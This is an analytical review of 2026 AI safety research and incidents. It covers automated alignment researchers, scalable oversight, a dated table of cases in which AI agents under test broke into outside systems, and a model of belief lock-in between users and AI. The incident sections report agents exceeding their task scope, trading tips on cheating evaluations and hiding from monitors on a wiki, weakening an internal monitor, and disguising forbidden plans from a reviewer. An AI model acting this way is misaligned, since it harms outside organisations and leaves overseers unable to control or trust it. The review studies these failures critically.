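Hossain and colleagues found that mixing leading and weaker models gave the most independent information, because the two groups made different mistakes. But a panel with more independent errors isn't always more accurate. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

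These results support the claim that AI systems share errors, but they are weaker evidence that people share fewer. Kohli reports that human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. However, Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. Researchers can do this for ordinary questions, but they have no trusted answers about whether a new, more capable model is scheming.

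### Automated researchers with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, is the best evidence so far that automated alignment research can work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten known failures in small models that anyone can download. The failures included deception, sycophancy and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document.

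For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. They could build on one another's results, but they never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

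share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

The best-scoring methods reduced all ten failures on another benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, models trained with them did better than the untrained model in an audit in which another AI system invented conversations to provoke the fault. The methods did not eliminate the failures. On the audit's scale, where 10 is worst, the winning method reduced obedience to hidden instructions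 from 8.7 to 2.1, but deception only from about 7.5 to 5.7.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

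Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument and say that their own task avoids the problem because it tests fixes on benchmarks chosen in advance. This is a reasonable answer for the experiment, since an agent can't raise a benchmark score by being persuasive. But people still have to judge what the benchmarks show, as Chen and colleagues did by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers from each one before accepting it.

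Another of their experiments shows how much depends on that choice. When a team of automated researchers worked on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on one of them. Someone with only the original benchmark would have reported a great success. Chen and colleagues could see the failure because they had other benchmarks for the same fault, and they acknowledge that some faults have none.

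Higher scores also stopped predicting better behaviour. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner's 5.7. However, Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, and the small models may already have been behaving about as well as they could.

To catch unwanted side effects, Chen and colleagues had to anticipate what might go wrong. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, a shortcut they had foreseen. The winner scored 21.6. In the main experiment, their check on general ability was weaker and could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell after each of the ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

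The study also relied heavily on related models. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits and judged them. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. If related models share blind spots, the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that Claude models tend to miss.

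In the experiment closest to the plan of having Agent N align Agent N+1, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise that score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen test would be.

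### Automated researchers without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that no benchmark could settle. They took each question from a different unpublished paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and whether people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

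They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering themselves and had started with sensible ideas, some close to the authors' own early ideas. But they abandoned these after small experiments and never started over. A second run of the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

The agent working on tables tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". It would be the same mistake to declare a model safe because six tests for scheming found nothing.

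AI reviewers noticed many of the problems the authors raised, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer usually returned a "weak reject" for papers the authors rejected outright. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts and others were far more critical, both agents gave the favourable review too much weight.

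The results fit Bowkis and colleagues' distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, since the same model did well when it had scores to improve and badly when it had to judge what the evidence showed. But the reviewers saw these errors clearly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents even gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. However, the reviewers were unusually well placed to find mistakes because they had already spent months on the same questions, whereas nobody will have worked out in advance whether Agent N+1 is scheming.

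Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design.

### Training agents for work that people can't check

If people can't reliably judge this work, training agents on human approval won't make them good at it. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

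Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better tests. But developers can't tell whether the skill has carried over without a reliable way to judge the harder task. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly may have learned little about honesty.

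Experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one give some grounds for hope. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models. Training on answers from the weaker models, which were right 79.2% of the time, raised the stronger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above that of their teachers. The stronger models gained more when the two models in a pair made different mistakes, which is a concern if models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues could measure these gains only because they knew the right answers.

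The other approach is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Many divide a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue over a claim until a human judge needs to settle only one disputed step. This helps if the steps are easier to judge than the whole, but some will still be fuzzy, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one.

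Combining the answers is a further problem, as the ten tests show. Even if a debate correctly established that each test catches half of all scheming models, the judge could underestimate the risk a hundredfold by treating the tests as independent. Bowkis and colleagues say no existing method solves this satisfactorily. Safety engineers sometimes map the connections between pieces of evidence, but this works only for connections somebody has noticed. An agent could select a few key studies so that people had less to combine, but they would then have to trust its selection.

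Researchers can test these remedies on questions with known answers. They could ask non-experts to supervise work that experts can check, or give agents questions from finished research that the agents haven't seen, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. If human researchers hid errors in a similar collection, comparing the detection rates would test whether AI-made errors are harder to find.

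## How fast do laboratories find and act on misalignment?

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing or training broke into the systems of several outside organisations. Company reports, documents tabled in Australia's parliament and press accounts give enough dates to measure some of the developers' delays in noticing the break-ins and then in telling anyone about them. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, but OpenAI has searched its records hard since July, so its large share doesn't show that its models behave worse than other companies'.

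### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki as a message board | About two months, including part of June | Unclear, but weeks before September | Early September | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers |
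| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September (government told on 10 September) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI named as the source on 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| Meta's models break into outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear |
| Anthropic reports a fourth case | Unclear | Unclear | By 10 September | Anthropic |
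| An OpenAI agent breaks into a New South Wales government system | Around the start of October | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents weaken an internal monitor | 3 and 6 October | The same days | 20 October | OpenAI |
| Agents said to run on Google's Gemini 4 Argon probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unclear | 16 November | Epoch AI |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intruder itself and disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, nine days after the break-in began, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating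 the same incident.

The Medicare breach took much longer to emerge. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

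The government therefore heard 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 55 days to record the breach, a delay that better monitoring could have shortened. It then took another 29 days to tell the government, which it could have shortened only by deciding to speak sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. There were further delays within the government. Services Australia first looked at the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office didn't hear of the breach for nine days.

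OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. It didn't say when it had learned of the episode.

Less is known about the other companies. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) reported three separate breaches. Anadolu Agency dated the earliest to April, so at least 91 days passed before Anthropic disclosed it. Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Gemini case comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали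 реальный сайт* (2026), a secondary account that cites BleepingComputer. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran those agents, and Epoch AI could not confirm which model they used, so the case does not show how quickly Google finds faults in its own tests.

### Misaligned behaviour and faulty tests

A badly designed test can push an agent towards bad behaviour, or put a real target where the agent expects a practice one. The Hugging Face break-in involved both a faulty test and misaligned behaviour. It happened during testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit security flaws. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

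Fixing the benchmark would have removed much of the temptation. But the agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI itself described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Users will also set impossible tasks by accident, so developers need to know how their agents respond.

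The Medicare breach was misaligned behaviour, because the request was to research medical spending, not to break into a portal. The wiki episode was also misaligned behaviour, because agents used the site to trade tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. So were the October cases, in which agents weakened an internal monitor during ordinary coding work. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the October cases.

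Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first three cases involved misconfigured evaluations. Whether they also involved misalignment depends on what the models had reason to believe. An agent that attacks a real company because its testers told it that every system within reach was a practice target is following its instructions. If it notices that the target is real and continues, its behaviour is also misaligned. The Epoch AI case seems to involve both a faulty set-up and misalignment, since the agents probed a live website that the experimenters had left within their reach. Meta's cases are not documented well enough to classify.

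### Why the table understates the delays

The table can include only incidents that somebody has found, and quick discoveries enter it sooner than slow ones. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in January and finds half of them after 30 days and the other half after 300. A table compiled in June would list 50 incidents with an average delay of 30 days, although the average for all 100 is 165 days. If the developer never found the second half, a table compiled at any later date would still show an average of 30 days.

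Whether a breach is discovered also depends on the victim. Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its systems within days, while Services Australia might never have noticed. Small organisations without security staff are probably underrepresented in lists of known breaches.

OpenAI's search for incidents reaches back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it can't find older ones. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review. It told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and only a few of these incidents have become public in any detail. Anthropic's first count also seems to have been incomplete. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported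 in September that the company had found a fourth case.

Two separate searches would allow a rough estimate of what remains hidden. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once. If a company's search finds *a* incidents, an outside search finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose a company finds 100 incidents and outsiders find 10, of which 5 are also on the company's list. The company found half of the outsiders' cases, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which would put the total around 200. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, which is likely. It would still give the public some idea of how complete the company's list was, if the company let outsiders compare the two lists.

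### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Finding a problem is only useful if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs that its agents were evading their restrictions:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.
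- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days after that.

The break-in came 46 days after the first of these signs and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

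The delay may have made the fault worse, because the research model that led the attack had trained while the earlier message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions. In one case, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a reward for success. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

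Undetected cheating can therefore reinforce itself through rewards. This feedback loop is more dangerous if the cheating also weakens the checks, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. METR found small misrepresentations of what an agent had done in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

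### Normalisation of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how an organisation can see warnings and carry on. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when people repeatedly see a departure from their own standards, find that nothing bad follows, and come to accept it.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one joint. Engineers had known since 1981 that O-rings sometimes came back damaged, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage and concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, so flights continued. With each safe return, further damage seemed more normal. The night before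 the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following rules that had gradually come to permit the danger.

They also misread the data by concentrating on the flights with damage, among which the effect of temperature was hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster looked at all 24 earlier flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 launched in warmer weather. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest. Similarly, a list of AI incidents can't show which conditions make incidents more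 likely if it leaves out the runs without incidents.

OpenAI's decision in June looks somewhat like normalisation of deviance. Its staff knew that agents were misusing a service and let the run continue. Cheating in tests was also familiar to OpenAI, which describes it as a long-standing problem in all current leading models and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. People who expect agents to cheat have less reason to be alarmed by another case.

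Other parts of the record don't fit the idea that people gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. NASA and Thiokol accepted O-ring damage through formal reviews over more than four years, but only six weeks passed between OpenAI's first sighting and the break-in. In July the company treated the compromised service as a security incident and took it offline the same day. The leaders responsible for responding didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so they can hardly have come to regard it as normal.

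Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits July better. It means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people who need it. One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it again in June, but the people who decided to restart the tests seem not to have connected the two sightings. Sending reports of strange behaviour to the same place would address this, and OpenAI says it is now doing so. If the problem was normalisation, that would not be enough, because people would still dismiss the reports they received.

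An investigator would need OpenAI's earlier alerts and the reasons staff gave for dismissing them to tell the two explanations apart. If normalisation is the right explanation, staff became readier to dismiss alerts as they saw more harmless cases. METR could not examine this because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident.

### Competition and the pause pledge

Vaughan also describes the pressure to keep launching, and AI developers feel a similar pressure from their rivals. On 24 February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

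A serious argument supports the change. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the frontier moves almost as fast as before, and less careful companies control it. The pause therefore makes the world little safer, and the careful developer loses influence over industry practice and access to the newest models for safety research.

A promise to pause only when holding a significant lead works badly if every developer makes it, because at most one can hold such a lead over all the others. If five companies made this promise, at least four would be free to continue at any moment, and in a close race all five would be. The decision to pause would also depend on how advanced a company's rivals are, which the company can only estimate, and its staff might find it convenient to believe that the race is close because they could then continue.

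Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training six months after removing the pledge, so a company can still pause without having promised to. The removal is therefore better evidence about what Anthropic wants to be bound by than about what it will do after a warning. There is also little direct evidence that competition caused the delays in the table. OpenAI restarted its tests a day after its July fixes, but it didn't attribute the decision to commercial pressure in its report.

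### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Developers sometimes use their employees' opinions to decide which safeguards a model needs, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short of the level requiring stronger safeguards. According to the system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools.

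Employees who use a model every day know things that benchmarks don't measure. But 16 is a small sample, so by the formula that Navaie applied to ten alignment papers, a result of none in 16 is compatible with up to 19% of all staff holding the opposite view. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but colleagues could still all be wrong together, which is a more serious problem. They use the same tools, hear the same internal arguments and usually have a financial interest in the company. They may also know that a "yes" would have unwelcome consequences. The survey was about capability, and staff would find it even harder to judge whether a model was concealing its aims.

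Surveys might work better for uncovering facts that employees already know than for judging a model's abilities, where 16 people answering "no" still leaves much doubt. Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the German wiki for weeks before the public did. An anonymous survey run by outsiders could have asked whether anyone knew of a serious incident that the company had not disclosed, and a single "yes" would have justified an investigation.

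### Pauses and shelved releases

The same companies also stopped work when doing so required considerable sacrifice. After OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, it blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it reported having shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives.

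OpenAI's later pauses affected products. In August it suspended reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

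Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses came after breaches had happened, and some came after the public had learned of them. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger counterexample to the view that developers ignore warnings. In September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on its own evidence before release, which it had not done with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The decision doesn't prove a lasting change, since OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and by November it had published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

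OpenAI also seems to be detecting incidents faster. It took up to 55 days to record the Medicare breach in June and nine days to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack in July. In October it caught both agents that weakened its monitor on the day they did so, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

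Some of this improvement could be an illusion, because recent incidents that take a long time to find are still missing from the table. An agent that broke into a system on 6 October and went unnoticed for as long as the Medicare intruder would not have been found until 30 November. But the new monitoring is a reason to believe at least part of the improvement is real. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, which makes the test a favourable one.

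OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. The review covers far more evidence than a survey or a small test could, but how reassuring the result is depends on how often the search would recognise a breach. Anthropic could measure this by planting some examples.

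### What METR and Redwood found, and on what terms

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own inquiry was under way. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks.

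The outside report therefore adds findings and an interpretation that differ from the company's. METR accepted no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out.

OpenAI set the terms, however, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems and the quality of its response. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had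 influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to weigh scrutinizing a company against keeping their access to it. A similar problem arises in Holman and Bruner's model, in which an industry can influence a field by choosing whom to support. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and much of its report is unfavorable to OpenAI. Investigators' dependence on access would do more harm if a company could replace them with less critical ones.

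METR has since argued for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Who may look, publish and stop

METR and Redwood arrived only after the damage was done. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. If evaluators had already been inside OpenAI, they could have seen the 27 June alert while there was still time to act on it. But embedded evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, so the company could decide which systems they saw.

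The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It would bring outside examination to more companies, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Illinois has an audit law, and a legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary one when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic's pause pledge shows. An audit can still miss much if the auditor sees only the records the company selects. Prosecutors have stronger powers to demand evidence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and California's has sued the company, according to Enikos' *Google* (2026).

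Outside evaluators need the right to publish their findings as much as they need access. An evaluator who learned of the Medicare breach in August but could report it only to OpenAI would not have helped Services Australia. OpenAI still chooses what to report under the voluntary policy it set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki but would not say when, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks.

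An embedded evaluator or an auditor could warn a company that a training run was dangerous, but the warning alone wouldn't give them the power to stop it. The accord leaves that decision with the companies, and a regulator or court can force a halt after an audit only if it has authority to act on the result. Outsiders could be given a limited power to stop a project without managing it. For example, a company could agree in advance that an evaluator's warning would pause a run for 48 hours while the board reviewed the evidence. OpenAI already expects its own staff to pause a run when they can't rule out a serious alert within half an hour, so the main change would be to let someone outside the company trigger the pause.

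## When does an error become permanent?

The power to pause a training run is useful only while people can recognise an error and insist on correcting it. They could lose that ability in several ways. A group that relies on an AI system for advice might become so confident in a shared mistake that new evidence no longer changes its mind. AI systems that evade oversight might help build their successors faster than developers can repair the damage. Or people might see a problem clearly only after losing the economic and political power to act on it.

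### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and two colleagues, models a group estimating an unknown quantity. In each round, every member measures the quantity, with random errors that average to zero. Members also hear what others believe and treat it as separate evidence. They keep measuring throughout, whereas Zollman's researchers go wrong because they stop testing the better method.

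Suppose a user makes ten measurements and reports the result to an AI system that has no other information, which repeats it back. If the user mistakes this for independent support and trusts it fully, the user will act as if there had been twenty measurements. The user then reports this stronger belief, and the system repeats that too.

In the model, each member has a private belief, which is the average of their own measurements, and an aggregate belief, which also includes what they have heard. Every belief has a precision, which represents how much evidence seems to support it. If each measurement counts as one unit, a member's private precision *p* after *t* rounds is simply *t*. The precision *q* of the aggregate belief follows this rule:

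*q*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t* + 1) + *w* × (the other member's *q* at time *t*)

The number *w* is how much one member trusts the other. At 0 the member ignores the other's belief, and at 1 the member considers the other's evidence as good as their own. The member's new aggregate belief is an average of their private belief and the other's belief, weighted by the two terms in the rule.

For a larger group, Qiu and colleagues put all the trust values into a table called the trust matrix, **W**, in which row *i* and column *j* show how much member *i* trusts member *j*. The rule becomes:

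**q**(*t* + 1) = **p**(*t* + 1) + **Wq**(*t*)

Each round multiplies the old claims by **W** again. The spectral radius of **W** is the factor by which each round enlarges or shrinks them in the long run. If it is below 1, repeated claims fade and the group converges on the true value. If it is above 1, repeated claims grow exponentially while real evidence grows only at a steady rate, so the group settles on a false value.

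The condition is simple for one AI system and *N* − 1 users who don't talk to one another. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI system's. If every user claims *q* units of evidence, the AI system adds (*N* − 1)λ₁*q* to its own total. Each user then takes back λ₂ times that amount. A claim therefore returns to the users multiplied by

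(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

Lock-in occurs if this number, (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, is above 1. (The trip takes two rounds, so the spectral radius is the square root of this number.) With 100 users, *N* is 101. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.09, the number is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and the group recovers from its early errors. If they are both 0.11, the number is 1.21, and the group locks in.

The table shows how much of each user's precision comes directly from that user's own measurements, calculated from the model's equations.

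| Round | Mutual trust of 0.09 | Mutual trust of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 23% |
| 50 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 19% | 0.01% |

When trust is 0.09, the share levels off at about 17%, so new measurements continue to improve the belief. Listening to the AI system even helps, because each user's estimate eventually becomes as accurate as if the user had made about 22 times as many measurements alone. When trust is 0.11, the first 50 rounds determine about 99% of the final belief, however long the group keeps measuring.

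The theorem shows that the group has no chance of settling on exactly the true value, but not how large the error will be. In the 0.11 example, the final belief would typically be wrong by about 3% of the usual error in a single measurement, because the group pools a lot of good evidence before its belief freezes. With stronger trust, the belief would freeze sooner and rest on fewer measurements. The error could also be much larger if everyone's measurements shared a bias, which the model assumes they don't.

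The trust needed for lock-in falls as the group grows. With a million users, mutual trust of just over 0.001 would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people probably give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

The printed theorem also has a notation error, which makes the private belief the one that fails to reach the true value. But a private belief is an average of unbiased measurements, so it always approaches the true value, whatever anyone else says. The proof in the appendix concerns the aggregate belief, and the theorem makes sense if it refers to the aggregate belief too.

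### Losing trust and noticing repetition

The basic model keeps trust fixed. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to cases where trust changes slowly, but only if the loop continues to amplify claims. If trust falls far enough, the group can recover.

Suppose mutual trust between the 100 users and the AI system is 0.11 for 50 rounds and then drops to 0.09. The exaggerated claims from the first 50 rounds then shrink by about 10% a round. After another 50 rounds, they make up only about 6% of each user's precision. So in this model a modest loss of trust can undo lock-in, even though more evidence can't.

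Real users might lose trust in the AI system if their own results kept contradicting it. The users in the model never make that comparison, and real users might not either if they had stopped checking answers for themselves or if the subject offered no clear results to check.

The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. If the AI system learned only from users' own measurements, and not from their overall beliefs, there would be no loop. This would be hard to arrange with ordinary text, because developers often can't tell which ideas a person got from an AI system. But they wouldn't need to remove every repetition. In the 0.11 example, discarding half of the repeated material would reduce 1.21 to about 0.6, well below the threshold.

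Qiu and colleagues mention two other influences that could weaken lock-in: abilities that AI systems acquire without human data, and fact-checking by people. They leave open how these would interact with the loop. Giving each user a personal AI system would raise the threshold for lock-in but not rule it out. With a single user, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so either the user or the AI system has to trust the other more than itself.

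### Simulated beliefs and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested whether beliefs expressed in words would behave like the numbers in the model. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI language model, play members of a group, and another copy play an authority that the agents consulted each round. The agents thought the authority was an expert, but it got its opinions from them. The agents discussed four claims from a debating forum on Reddit, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. A larger language model placed each agent's belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

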